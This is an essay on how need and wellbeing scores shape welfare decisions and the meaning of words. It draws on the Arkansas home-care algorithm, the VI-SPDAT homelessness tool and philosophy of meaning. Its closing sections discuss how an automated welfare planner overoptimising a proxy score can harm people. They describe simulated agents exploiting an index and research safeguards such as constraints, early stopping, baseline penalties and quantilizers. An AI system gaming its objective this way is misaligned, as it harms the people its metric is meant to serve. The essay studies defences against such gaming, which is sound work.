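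*Outline for a critical theory of needs* summarises Fraser's early work as saying that people struggle first to have a need recognised as political, then over how to interpret it, and then over how the state responds. A need score mostly affects interpretation. People may agree that a homeless woman needs shelter but disagree about whether she needs a hostel bed, a flat of her own, or a flat far away from a violent husband. Designing a form to record only nights spent outdoors means choosing the interpretation in which a hostel bed is enough.

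Fraser (1989), in *The Struggle over Needs*, argues that some interpretations of need are better than others, even if every interpretation comes from someone with an interest. She judges an interpretation partly by whether people reached it on fair and equal terms, and partly by whether accepting it would put some groups at a disadvantage. A critic replies in *On Nancy Fraser's “Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation”* (2020) that she leaves needs without foundation. The objection has some force, because a fair discussion among people who know nothing about diabetes could conclude that nobody needs insulin. Her tests work better for deciding what help should look like once people agree on the harm to be avoided.

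In *Fortunes of Feminism*, Fraser also credits the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas with seeing that welfare bureaucracies take over their clients' capacity to interpret their own needs. The claim is hard to test in general, but two American programmes came to use a score to decide what people needed, and the reactions of the people involved are well documented.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

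Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to recommend how many hours of care they should get. That year the state began setting the hours with an algorithm. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that an assessor still came and asked a long list of questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers, including those about fever, weight loss and ventilator use. It sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

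Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The algorithm cut this to 32, although her condition had not improved, and increased other people's hours.

The groups came from research on how much care people with similar characteristics had used. That is a sensible way to share out a limited budget, but it measures past use, and assessors could no longer add hours for someone who lived alone or had an unreliable daughter. Some questions also produced misleading answers. For example, an assessor answering one about foot problems recorded that an amputee had none. The software supplier had also mistakenly used a version that did not properly account for diabetes, and an error in coding cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

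Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor whose work the system was based on, said it was fairer than leaving the decision to individual assessors. That was a reasonable defence, since two nurses might give people with the same condition very different hours. But clients could not find out why their hours had fallen. Legal Aid of Arkansas took up their case, and some clients told the courts that they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and become more isolated. In 2018 a state judge ruled the system invalid because the state had not adopted it through the proper public procedure, and Arkansas later replaced it with a different assessment.

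For two years, Arkansas officially treated the number of hours the software produced as the number a person needed. There is little sign that Dobbs or her lawyers came to think of need that way. They argued throughout that she needed more than 32 hours, which would have made no sense if "need" had meant the score. People could also recognise the errors in the code only because they had some other idea of what the hours should have been. The case is strong evidence that a metric can determine an institution's decisions, but it does little to show that a metric changes how people think about need.

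### Scoring vulnerability among homeless people

American cities have far fewer subsidised homes than homeless people. In the 2010s the federal government began requiring local agencies to assess everyone in a standard way and prioritise those in greatest need. Many chose a free questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which the consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released in 2013. It took a few minutes and needed no clinical training.

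The questions covered how long someone had been homeless, their use of ambulances and hospitals, their health, their drinking and drug use, and risks such as exchanging sex for money. In the second version for single adults, the answers added up to a score between 0 and 17. A score of 8 or more pointed to long-term housing with support, 4 to 7 to short-term help with rent, and 3 or less to no housing help.

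The tool measured what people were willing to tell a stranger. Suppose two women have each been attacked on the street, and one has told a doctor and says so, while the other has learned not to discuss such things with officials. The first will probably score higher. The form also treated need as a list of things wrong with a person, so a healthy man whose only problem was that he could not afford rent would score close to zero. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described people in Los Angeles who had given the system intimate details about themselves and were still waiting for a home.

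Molly Brown and her colleagues reported in 2018 that VI-SPDAT scores were not very reliable and did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness. In 2019 Catriona Wilkey and her colleagues found that white people received higher scores than people of colour in the communities they examined. OrgCode announced in late 2020 that it would phase the tool out. It had always described the VI-SPDAT as a way of sorting people for fuller assessment, but some agencies had treated the score as the decision.

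That shift from sorting to deciding closely resembles application capture. It didn't require anyone to believe that need was a number from 0 to 17. A caseworker with one vacant flat and 40 applicants had to justify her choice to the 39 she turned down, and "she scored 14" was much easier to defend than "I was worried about her". But critics could show that the scores were biased only by comparing them with some other standard of need, and the tool's own makers gave way to those critics.

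### What automation adds

Both systems used fixed formulas that were simple by the standards of 2026, and people had years to notice the effects and object. An automated planner could revise its need score every week, so an office might adopt several new versions before anyone finishes studying the first.

A planner could also give constant feedback. The travellers with Fitbits cancelled dinner because they could see at six o'clock how many steps they still had to take. An annual step count would hardly have affected their evening. A yearly wellbeing figure likewise gives a social worker little to aim at, but seeing her clients' scores after every visit could shape what she does on the next one. A planner that served a whole country would have a similar effect to a single dominant ranking, because staff who disliked its definition of need could not move to a neighbouring county that used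 another.

A planner built from official records would also miss what those records leave out. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of algorithms that predict whether students will graduate without considering whether they are becoming more curious. If Arkansas had trained a planner on its home-care records from 2016 and 2017, the planner would have put the needs of people like Dobbs at 32 hours.

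The biggest difference is that a planner might create new categories. Lena Wang (2026), a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that some machine-learning models construct social concepts when they make predictions. These differ from people's existing concepts because developers must make trade-offs when they build a model. Once in use, the models' concepts can replace human ones and change how people think of themselves. Wang therefore calls the models conceptual engineers, a term philosophers use for people who deliberately revise concepts.

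For example, a planner set to prevent serious harm might find that people who have moved twice in a year, stopped using their library card and changed pharmacy are unusually likely to end up in hospital. Officials would need a name for this group. If they called them "drifting households" and gave them a support worker, the category would soon have a budget, staff and training courses, and some families would start to describe themselves as drifting. Hacking's loop would then begin with a pattern that no person had noticed. The category might well be useful, since officials could use it to find people whom nobody was helping. But families could not easily dispute an interpretation of their needs based on a statistical pattern, and Fraser's demand that they take part in the interpretation would be hard to meet.

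Wang's argument is about what models can do, and it doesn't show how often people adopt a model's categories as their own. Credit scores have sorted people for decades, and most of those people still know that a bad score doesn't mean someone has a bad character.

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra give a more general account in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), identifying six ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices. Each has a plausible counterpart in the use of a need score.

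| Mechanism | How a need score might work this way |
|---|---|
| Adding options | An agency can rank every household in a region, which no team of social workers could do |
| Changing the cost of decisions | Refusing someone takes a glance at a screen instead of an hour in their kitchen |
| Enabling new relationships | Claimants come to depend on a software supplier they have never met |
| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | Officials expect claimants to disclose every illness before they offer help |
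| Changing the balance of power | Whoever sets the weights gains power over nurses and claimants |
| Changing perception | A nurse notices the symptoms on the form and overlooks the rest |

The mechanisms can reinforce one another. A nurse with less power to change the hours has less reason to notice anything that isn't on the form, and after a few years she may be worse at noticing it.

A reply published in 2025 stressed that people's concepts help determine how a technology changes their moral thinking, as well as being among the things it changes. The same score could affect two offices differently if their staff started with different ideas of need. Nurses who think that need includes company would see a form without it as incomplete, and might write "lonely" in the margin, while nurses who think that need is purely medical would find nothing missing.

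### Why GDP never came to mean welfare

The history of gross domestic product (GDP) suggests that heavy use of a metric is not enough to change what people count as welfare. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments have treated the growth of national income as a main sign of success, and newspapers have reported it every few months, yet people went on telling income and welfare apart. Simon Kuznets, who led the work on early official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could scarcely be inferred from them. In 1968 Robert Kennedy, then running for president, complained that the national product measured everything except what makes life worthwhile, and his audience had no trouble understanding him.

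Criticism of GDP also helped to produce the metrics that a welfare planner would use. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that growth did not seem to make countries happier over time. The United Nations first published the Human Development Index in 1990 as an alternative to ranking countries by income. In 2009, a commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi told the French government to look beyond GDP, and Britain introduced its four wellbeing questions in 2011.

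This is good evidence against the idea that people simply forget what a metric leaves out, but their actions are less reassuring. Finance ministers who agree with Kennedy have mostly gone on pursuing growth, which is what application capture would look like. And if Merry is right about the Human Development Index, governments soon became preoccupied with it, even though its makers had designed it to reduce the influence of national income figures.

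GDP may also be unusually easy to recognise as an imperfect measure of welfare, because people rarely confuse a country's income with their own happiness. "Life satisfaction" and "vulnerability score" sound more like the things they are meant to measure, so people may be slower to notice where the measure is wrong. Critics of GDP could also cite existing data on divorce, pollution and self-reported happiness. But an agency that stopped asking its nurses how many hours they thought each client needed would soon have no figures of its own to compare with the score.

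## Whether a change in use is a change in meaning

Suppose the government of the region with two million adults runs its planner for thirty years, and mean life satisfaction rises from 7.2 to 8.4. The day centres closed long ago and many pensioners see almost nobody, but they have learned to expect no better and give their lives a 9. Officials, newspapers and parents all call a high score "wellbeing", so everyone agrees that the region's wellbeing is excellent.

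The word may have changed its meaning, as "meat" did when it stopped meaning food in general. In that case people are saying something true about a score. Or it may have kept its meaning and people may believe something false, as doctors did when they thought bleeding cured fevers. Or people may only have stopped thinking about anything except the score, and would say, if asked, that the lonely pensioners were doing badly. Value capture could lead to any of these results.

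Anyone who wants to object would need a new word if the meaning had changed, evidence if people were mistaken, and only a reminder if they had stopped paying attention.

### If use fixes meaning

Many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work hold that the meaning of a word is its use. If everybody applies "wellbeing" only to high scores, it seems to follow that the word now means a high score.

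But people do more with the word "wellbeing" than apply it to things. They say that they moved house for their children's wellbeing, or that a friend had little of it in her last years. Hardly anyone would say that they moved for the sake of their children's survey answers. As long as people talk like this at home, they use the word for more than the score, even if official reports don't. The word might also have split into an official sense and an everyday one.

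Marchiori and Scharp offer a more precise way to decide in *What is conceptual disruption?* (2024). They hold that every concept has constitutive principles, which its users take for granted and expect others to take for granted. One such principle is that dogs are animals. If someone sincerely denies this, listeners have some reason to think she means something else by "dog", though she may just have strange beliefs about dogs. Constitutive principles can be false. For example, the everyday concept of time includes the principle that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer, which physicists have rejected since Einstein.

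On this account, an existing concept changes only when its constitutive principles do. One such principle for wellbeing is presumably that it is good for whoever has it. People could keep this principle and still come to believe that everyone with a high score has wellbeing. They would then have a new belief, possibly a false one, about the same thing.

### If the measurement is the meaning

The physicist Percy Bridgman took a much stricter view in 1927, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps people take to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman's experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had good reason to ask what a quantity meant when nobody could measure it. He concluded that length measured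 with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, which may share a name if the two methods agree wherever scientists can use both. For a strict operationalist, the people of year 30 are right about wellbeing, because the word only ever meant the survey result.

The standard objection is that this makes every measure valid by definition. If "wellbeing" means the answer to the life-satisfaction question, nobody can sensibly ask whether the question measures wellbeing well. Statisticians could not improve the question either, because a clearer one would define a different concept. A planner that revised its need score every week would use 52 different concepts of need in a year. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that Bridgman's approach would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, and would stop scientists from correcting their methods as their theories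 improved. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

Agreement between measures does not solve the problem. *Operationism again* describes a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Nobody would take this as confirmation, because everyone already has some idea of what each instrument is for. If a satisfaction survey and a mood-tracking app both gave the region 7.3, officials would likewise need an independent idea of wellbeing to know whether the match meant anything.

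A milder version of operationalism is still useful. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since they had last eaten, without denying that hunger was a feeling. A government can likewise treat its survey as a working definition that it expects to revise.

### If people can be wrong together

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what some words refer to depends partly on the world outside their users' heads. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Putnam concluded that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ while ours refers to H₂O, and that the two words differed in this way even before anyone knew chemistry. On this view, people who all thought water was an element had a false belief about H₂O.

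Richard Boyd extended the idea to moral words. Horgan and Timmons (1996) explain in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that Boyd thinks a word refers to a property when causal links between them tend to make what people say with the word more accurate about that property over time. He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If "wellbeing" works the same way, it might still refer to the friendship the planner had traded away, and the whole region could be mistaken about wellbeing.

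But Boyd's theory could also give the opposite answer. The survey has been the main cause of official statements about wellbeing for thirty years. If those statements have become steadily more accurate about scores and less accurate about people's lives, the word "wellbeing" may have come to refer to the score.

Whether the people of year 30 can be wrong about wellbeing depends largely on why they defer to the statisticians. People defer to doctors about arthritis because they think doctors know about the disease, and doctors can all be wrong about it. They defer to football's rule-makers about offside because the rule-makers decide what offside is. The people of year 30 can be wrong if they treat the statisticians like doctors, but not if they treat them like rule-makers.

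### Moral Twin Earth

In Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment against Boyd's theory, people on Moral Twin Earth use the word "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But suppose our use of the word tracks which actions have the best consequences, while theirs tracks which actions follow certain rules, such as never killing an innocent person. On Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties. If we say it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and they say it isn't, both statements could be true and we would not be disagreeing.

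Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly the wrong result. If the two peoples met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about what to do. They would have no such argument about "water" once they knew the chemistry. Horgan and Timmons also cite a real disagreement between Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick about whether government welfare spending was ever morally permissible. More reflection seemed unlikely to bring the two together, but it would be odd to conclude that they meant different things by "wrong".

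Suppose a visitor from year 0 meets an official from year 30. The visitor sees a pensioner who scores 9 and has spoken to nobody for a week, and says his wellbeing is poor. The official replies that it is excellent. If they mean different things by "wellbeing", they can both be right. Yet they seem to disagree, because each is using the word to decide whether he should get help. This suggests that a word with such a practical role can keep referring to the same thing even when people apply it by completely different standards, though it doesn't show who is right about the pensioner.

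Several philosophers resist the argument. Some say that the two sides differ only in attitude, as the visitor and the official would if one wanted to help the pensioner and the other did not. Others say that the two sides are arguing about how to use a word. J. L. Dowell doubts that ordinary speakers' intuitions about imaginary languages are reliable, because people can use their own words well without knowing what would make a foreign word mean the same. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the argument, because it already limits what a word can refer to by what its users are in a position to know about.

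Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, avoids the dispute about disagreement by considering one person, Simon, who is moved from Earth to a similar twin planet. Simon thinks that James, whom he met on the new planet, did what he ought to do, and that John, whom he remembers from Earth, did too. He concludes that both men have done what they ought to do at least once. If "ought" meant different things on the two planets, this simple inference would be a fallacy, which Hambly finds hard to believe.

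Someone who has lived through all thirty years is in a similar position. She might say that her mother had wellbeing in 2026 and her daughter has it in 2056, so both have had it. If the word had changed its meaning, she would be making a mistake she could not detect by thinking about it. Her reasoning sounds fine, though perhaps less obviously than Simon's.

Defenders of Boyd can add that some properties are so natural that words tend to refer to them even when people use the words differently. How well a life goes might be such a property, but the mean of 1,000 survey answers surely isn't. Hambly objects that what a word refers to could then differ from what people communicate with it. If everyone in year 30 used "wellbeing" to tell one another about scores, and everyone understood, learning that they had been referring to something else would not help them much.

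### Words that describe and evaluate

Simon's reasoning may sound safer because "ought" says almost nothing about what an action is like, whereas "wellbeing" is a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) apply the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of thick concepts to wellbeing. On this account, people ascribe wellbeing on the basis of facts, such as how a child is behaving, and then draw practical conclusions, such as that the child needs help. The facts that count are those connected with people's interests or values.

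So a word can keep its practical role and still change its subject. If a community called only tall men "brave", we would doubt that they were talking about bravery, however much they admired tall men. In the thirty-year case, people still conclude that they should fund whatever raises wellbeing, but they identify wellbeing by survey results, and high-scoring lives may have nothing in common that is good for the people living them. If so, people would still be acting on the word after the reason for doing so had gone.

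Scientists sometimes remove the evaluation from a concept on purpose. Alexandrova and Fabian give the example of Newtonian mass, which is useful whether or not it matches what people ordinarily mean by "mass". A ministry could make "wellbeing" a technical term in the same way. This would do little harm if the ministry also stopped treating more wellbeing as a reason to act. Alexandrova and Fabian instead want the people affected to have a say in how researchers define wellbeing.

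Väyrynen dissents, holding that thick concepts are evaluative only because of how people use them in conversation. On that view, "wellbeing" could come to mean a score and still convey approval, which would make the change in meaning harder to notice.

### Why a score cannot settle what people need

"Need" is harder to redefine than "wellbeing". The philosopher David Wiggins distinguishes needing something for a purpose one happens to have, as an arsonist needs a match, from needing something to avoid harm. He writes that in the second, stronger sense, the purpose is "fixed by virtue of the meaning of the word" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*).

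Suppose an agency rules that only people who score 8 or more need housing. A woman who scores 5 but will lose a foot to frostbite this winter without somewhere warm to stay still needs it. The agency can make her ineligible, but changing how it describes her won't prevent the frostbite. If everyone used "need" only for scores of 8 and above, they would either be wrong about her or no longer be using the word in Wiggins's sense, in which case someone would have to find another word for her situation.

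Brian Barry denied that needs have any special status. He thought saying someone needs a thing is always short for saying she needs it for some end, and that only the end matters. His view would give the agency more freedom, because it could choose the end. But once it had decided that nobody should freeze, whether the woman needed a room to avoid freezing would still be a question of fact.

In *To Have a Need*, Colton agrees that needs are roughly what people require to avoid harm but finds Wiggins's detailed account inadequate. He adds that people also need things that reduce danger, so a family can need a smoke alarm even if their house never catches fire. This view fits need scores better, since many of them estimate risk, but those estimates can be wrong too.

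What people need can change without any change in what "need" means. Many people now regard central heating and internet access as needs. If people can claim a benefit only online, someone without internet access may go hungry, so she needs the connection in the old sense of the word. Changed circumstances like these are often a better explanation than the one sceptics suspect, that a need is only a want that society expects people to be able to satisfy.

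The weak point in Wiggins's account is "harm". If people came to judge harm by scores as well, their idea of need would change too. Because of looping effects, this could happen more easily with loneliness than with frostbite.

### When measurement improves a concept

People once judged temperature by touch. A deep cellar feels cool in summer and warm in winter, but a thermometer kept there hardly moves. People could accept the correction because they could see that coming in from hotter or colder air had distorted their sense of touch. Physicists also corrected thermometers against one another. Thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and air agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had marked the scale, but differed in between, and physicists spent decades working out which to trust.

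Throughout these changes, stoves were still hotter than snow and ice still melted when it got warm enough, so we can reasonably say that the subject stayed the same. Even now, as Horgan and Timmons point out, "temperature" does not mean "mean molecular kinetic energy", although scientists treat the two as one property.

A satisfaction survey could improve people's idea of wellbeing in the same way. It might show that long commutes make people unhappier than they expected, and people who moved closer to work could confirm it. But relying on the thirty-year score means rejecting the visitor's judgement about the lonely pensioner without showing what the visitor got wrong, and the region has no second instrument to check the score against. Unlike a room's temperature, people's answers also change with their expectations.

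Intelligence is a more contested case. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered this as a starting point that later research might extend, although it sounds like crude operationalism. He admitted that the word's ordinary meaning was much broader and that psychologists would have done better to use a more technical term.

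The confusion he had in mind was already widespread. Psychologists had defined a technical term, but the public drew conclusions from the word's ordinary meaning. US Army tests had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, and people were alarmed to hear that they lived in a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring explained that test scores stop rising at around that age, while skill and knowledge presumably keep growing. Some competent army surgeons had even scored badly. According to the website History Matters, the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six essays in 1922, and some people thought it undemocratic for experts to assign a man his place in life.

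Poverty lines cause similar trouble. Governments often count households as poor if they have less than 60% of the median income. If the median is £500 a week, the line is £300 and a household on £295 counts as poor. If a recession cuts the median to £480, the line falls to £288 and the same household no longer counts as poor, although it has no more money. A relative line makes sense because poverty is partly being unable to live as other people do. But few people would say that the recession had lifted the household out of poverty, so the official definition has not replaced the ordinary idea.

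### Changing the concept or changing the subject

Conceptual engineers disagree about how far they can revise a concept before they change the subject. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that doing so does not solve philosophical problems about the everyday concepts. Someone who asked whether the pensioners were living well could make the same objection if told only that they scored 9 on the welfare metric.

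Herman Cappelen replies that people can stay on the same topic while the meaning of a word shifts. For instance, people in 1900 and 2000 could both have opinions about marriage, although the law had changed what marriage involved. Others think a revised concept keeps its subject if it serves the same purpose as the old one. That test is hard to apply to "wellbeing" because the concept serves several purposes. A wellbeing score may be good for comparing two policies but is little help to someone deciding whether to visit her father.

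Marchiori and Scharp use the concept of death to show how people revise a concept when they have to. Doctors used to count people as dead if they could not breathe on their own, and as not dead if their hearts were beating. In the 1950s, ventilators kept hearts beating in patients who could not breathe unaided, so these patients counted as both dead and not dead. Marchiori and Scharp call this a conceptual conflict, in which a known fact is inconsistent with a concept's constitutive principles.

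Experts resolved the conflict by defining death as the loss of brain activity. This left them without a precise term for patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains had stopped working, and the new concept of brain death filled that gap.

A planner could cause a similar conflict. People now assume that someone with high wellbeing is satisfied and not deprived of company. If the planner lowers pensioners' expectations, it could produce pensioners who are satisfied but alone. The region could drop the assumption about company, changing the concept of wellbeing so that these pensioners count as having it. Or it could keep the old concept and introduce a term such as "resigned satisfaction" for what the survey had found, so that people could still say what was wrong.

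Perhaps nobody would notice a conflict. Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, describe "conceptual misalignment", in which people keep using a concept without difficulty although it no longer expresses the values that, on reflection, they would want it to express. Concepts can also change without any conflict or gap to prompt a debate. There was much public argument over the redefinition of death, but the meaning of "wellbeing" might shift slightly with each of thirty annual reports.

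Hopster and colleagues also distinguish a concept from a conception, which is a particular interpretation of that concept. John Rawls, for example, offered his theory of justice as one conception of justice. If the score is only the region's official conception of wellbeing, a later government could replace it without changing what "wellbeing" means.

### Testing for a change of meaning

A researcher could tell people in year 30, "The score is up but we are worse off." If they found this as baffling as talk of a four-sided triangle, that would suggest a change of meaning. If they replied, "No, we aren't, look at the figures", they would have understood the sentence and disagreed, perhaps because they held a false belief. If they replied, "Now you mention it, yes", they had probably only stopped paying attention.

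People might understand that sentence but be baffled by "The score is up but our wellbeing is down". "Wellbeing" would then have come to mean the score, but people could still make the complaint in other words. It would be much more serious if they had no words for it. GDP passes the test easily, since people often say that the economy has grown and they are worse off. "Need" passed it in Arkansas, when Tammy Dobbs's lawyers argued that she needed more care than the software allowed.

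The researcher could also ask how well life goes for people who have no score, such as a baby, a medieval peasant or a character in a novel. Anyone who can answer has some standard besides the survey. The researcher could then tell people that officials raised the mean by deleting the lowest answers, and ask whether wellbeing rose. People who say no are treating the score as evidence of something else. A case in which the mean rose because people lowered their expectations would be a worse test, because a hedonist might count that rise as real.

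A government would learn most by asking such questions from the first year and repeating them in the same words, since people in year 30 may not remember how they used to talk. It should question officials separately from residents, because officials work with the score every day. But officials might understand the complaint and still never act on it. The government could check by counting how often officials rejected the highest-scoring policy because they thought it would leave people worse off.

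## Technical limits on what the planner may do

Officials could build limits into the planner's search so that it never recommends certain policies, however well they score. Without such limits, they would have to reject, one at a time, the high-scoring policies they think would leave people worse off.

### Floors and side constraints

The most direct limit is a constraint. The planner looks for the policy p that solves this problem:

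maximise W(p), subject to H₁(p) ≤ b₁, H₂(p) ≤ b₂, …

W is the welfare score, each H is a named harm, and each b is the most of that harm the government will accept. A floor works the same way but sets a minimum for something good.

Suppose the region allows at most 2% of homes to be dangerously cold and at most 5% of pensioners to go a week without company.

| Policy | Predicted gain in satisfaction | Cold homes | Isolated pensioners |
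|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.5% | 9.0% |
| B | 0.14 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| C | 0.10 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Without the limits, the planner chooses A. With them it chooses B, and no gain in satisfaction, however large, would make A acceptable.

This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions. A planner tends to choose a policy close to a limit, because the remaining gains are there. If the prediction of isolation has a standard error of 1 percentage point, B has about a 42% chance of exceeding the 5% limit. To cut that risk to 5%, the government would have to require predicted isolation of about 3.4% or less, and the planner would then choose C.

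A floor can prevent some of the harm that comes from maximising an incomplete proxy. In Neth's example, a planner that maximised happiness and ignored beauty ended with no beauty and a total value of 4.25. With a floor of 2 units of beauty, it would end with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6. People who started with 3 of each would keep the same total instead of losing 1.75. Setting this floor doesn't require deciding how much beauty is worth, but enforcing it requires someone to tell when only 2 units are left. That may be difficult, since beauty was left out of the proxy for being hard to measure.

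Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing the objective to writing the constraints. Officials who left loneliness out of the metric may well leave it out of the list of harms too. Limits can also conflict. If a recession leaves no policy that meets all of them, the problem has no solution until somebody decides which limit to relax.

### Folding everything into one index

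A government could instead include each harm in the score. In Neth's example, a planner that maximised happiness plus a tenth of beauty would keep about 0.86 units of beauty and reach a total value of 5.05. If the weight on beauty were below about 1/19, the planner would keep none.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, tries to make an index safer by multiplying its parts instead of adding them. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, wants regulators to judge automation by its effect on this index:

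HUF = A × W × E

A stands for agency, which depends on employment, adequate pay and what happens to the working hours that automation saves. W stands for wellbeing, which depends on time for family and rest. E stands for economic stability, which depends on income per head, inequality and employment. If any part falls to zero, so does the whole index.

Kandasamy tested the index in a simulation with three players: a government, industry and the population. When the players followed formulas derived from the index, they stayed close to the recommended level of automation. Players that instead learned by trial and error, with the index as their only reward, automated 30 to 40 hours of the working week in the setting modelled on the United States. Wellbeing rose from 1.0 to between 2.0 and 2.4, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75. The index reached 1.4 to 1.7, compared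 with about 0.9 without automation. Multiplying the parts of the index did little to protect agency, because doubling wellbeing more than offset losing a quarter of agency.

Kandasamy concludes that governments should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the index. In this model, redistribution means the share of saved hours that people gain for family and rest. Kandasamy puts the American minimum at about 42%.

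The experiment is better evidence for separate floors in general than for this particular floor. Under the paper's formula, wellbeing can double at 40 automated hours only if people gain at least 37% of those hours, and at 30 automated hours only if they gain about half. The players that learned by trial and error were therefore probably close to the proposed floor or above it. A floor on agency itself would have ruled out their solution.

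### Stopping early

A planner can also do less harm by optimising less. Karwowski and colleagues, who treat policies as points in a solid and objectives as directions, worked out when it should stop. Officials first supply an angle, θ, at least as large as the angle between the metric's direction and welfare's. The planner stops when

gain in score per unit of change in policy < sin θ × fastest possible gain

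If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so the planner stops once the score is rising at less than half its fastest rate. At that point, the planner's path is more than 60° from the metric's direction. Welfare's direction could be another 30° away on the other side of the metric's, more than 90° from the planner's path, so the next step could lower welfare. Until then, no objective within 30° of the metric can have started to fall.

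In Neth's example, the angle between happiness alone and the sum of happiness and beauty is 45°, and sin 45° is about 0.71. A planner that starts with 2 units of each raises happiness to 4 without losing any beauty. After that, it would gain only 0.24 units of happiness per unit of movement, which is less than 0.71, so it stops with a total value of 6. If officials had wrongly put the angle at 10°, the planner would have continued to about 4.09 units of happiness and 1.58 of beauty, a total of 5.67. People who started with 3 units of each would then be worse off.

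In every simulation that Karwowski and colleagues ran, the rule prevented the true reward from rising and then falling. However, it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The planner stops as soon as any objective within the angle would fall, even if welfare itself is still rising. If θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as having no rule. To estimate θ, officials need another way to judge welfare, such as asking experts to assess a sample of policies.

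### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a planner for straying from a baseline policy, such as what the government does now. Their method relies on the correlation, r, between the score and true welfare under that baseline. They proved that

gain in welfare ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the baseline. D measures how much the planner's behaviour differs from the baseline, and it grows quickly when the planner often does things that are rare there.

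Suppose officials now offer home visits to 10% of struggling households, and the planner would offer them to 28%. If nothing else changes, D is 0.36. With r at 0.8, the amount to subtract is also 0.36, so a predicted gain of 0.5 in the score guarantees a welfare gain of at least 0.175. If the planner offered visits to 46% of households, D would be 1.44 and the amount to subtract would be 0.72, so a predicted gain of 0.7 would not guarantee any improvement in welfare.

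The comparison must cover the situations that the planner brings about as well as its individual decisions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a planner on a proxy that favoured saving money on insulin. Penalising unusual doses did not improve patients' health, because slightly low but fairly ordinary doses together led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual combinations of dose and glucose level raised the health score from −72.6 under the baseline to −47.6 (in thousands), close to the −43.4 of a planner trained on health itself. Similarly, a welfare planner that cut a benefit by 1% a year might never make an unusual decision, yet eventually cause poverty that no official had seen before.

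The theorem guarantees nothing if the planner does something that never happens under the baseline. That is a serious restriction, because governments would want a planner partly to find policies nobody has tried. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised planner achieved only about a fifth of the improvement achieved by a planner trained on the full measure. Staying close to the baseline also preserves its faults, so if officials already neglect care home residents, a planner that copies those officials will do the same.

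### Choosing at random from good policies

A planner told only to reach a mean satisfaction of 7.3 might still choose an extreme policy as the surest way to get there, even though it doesn't have to maximise anything. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that avoids extremes by choosing partly at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions. For public policy, this could be the policies experienced officials might propose, weighted by how likely each proposal is. The quantilizer ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one at random.

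If q is 0.1, no policy becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so expected harm can't rise more than tenfold:

expected harm ≤ expected harm under the trusted distribution / q

If the officials' proposals have an expected harm of 0.02 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.2. It reaches that maximum if, for example, 2% of the proposals are disasters with a harm of 1 and all of them score in the top tenth, because a fifth of the proposals it chooses from are then disasters. A planner that always picked the highest-scoring proposal might choose a disaster every time. If q were 0.01, the limit would be 2, which is no protection when harm can't exceed 1.

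Unlike a list of floors, this guarantee covers harms that nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. But the result depends heavily on the trusted distribution. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* assumes that the objective may omit some failures, but not mistakes that its designers often make. Governments could easily violate this assumption. If officials regularly overlook care home residents and the survey does too, many of the trusted proposals will neglect them, and the score won't filter those proposals out.

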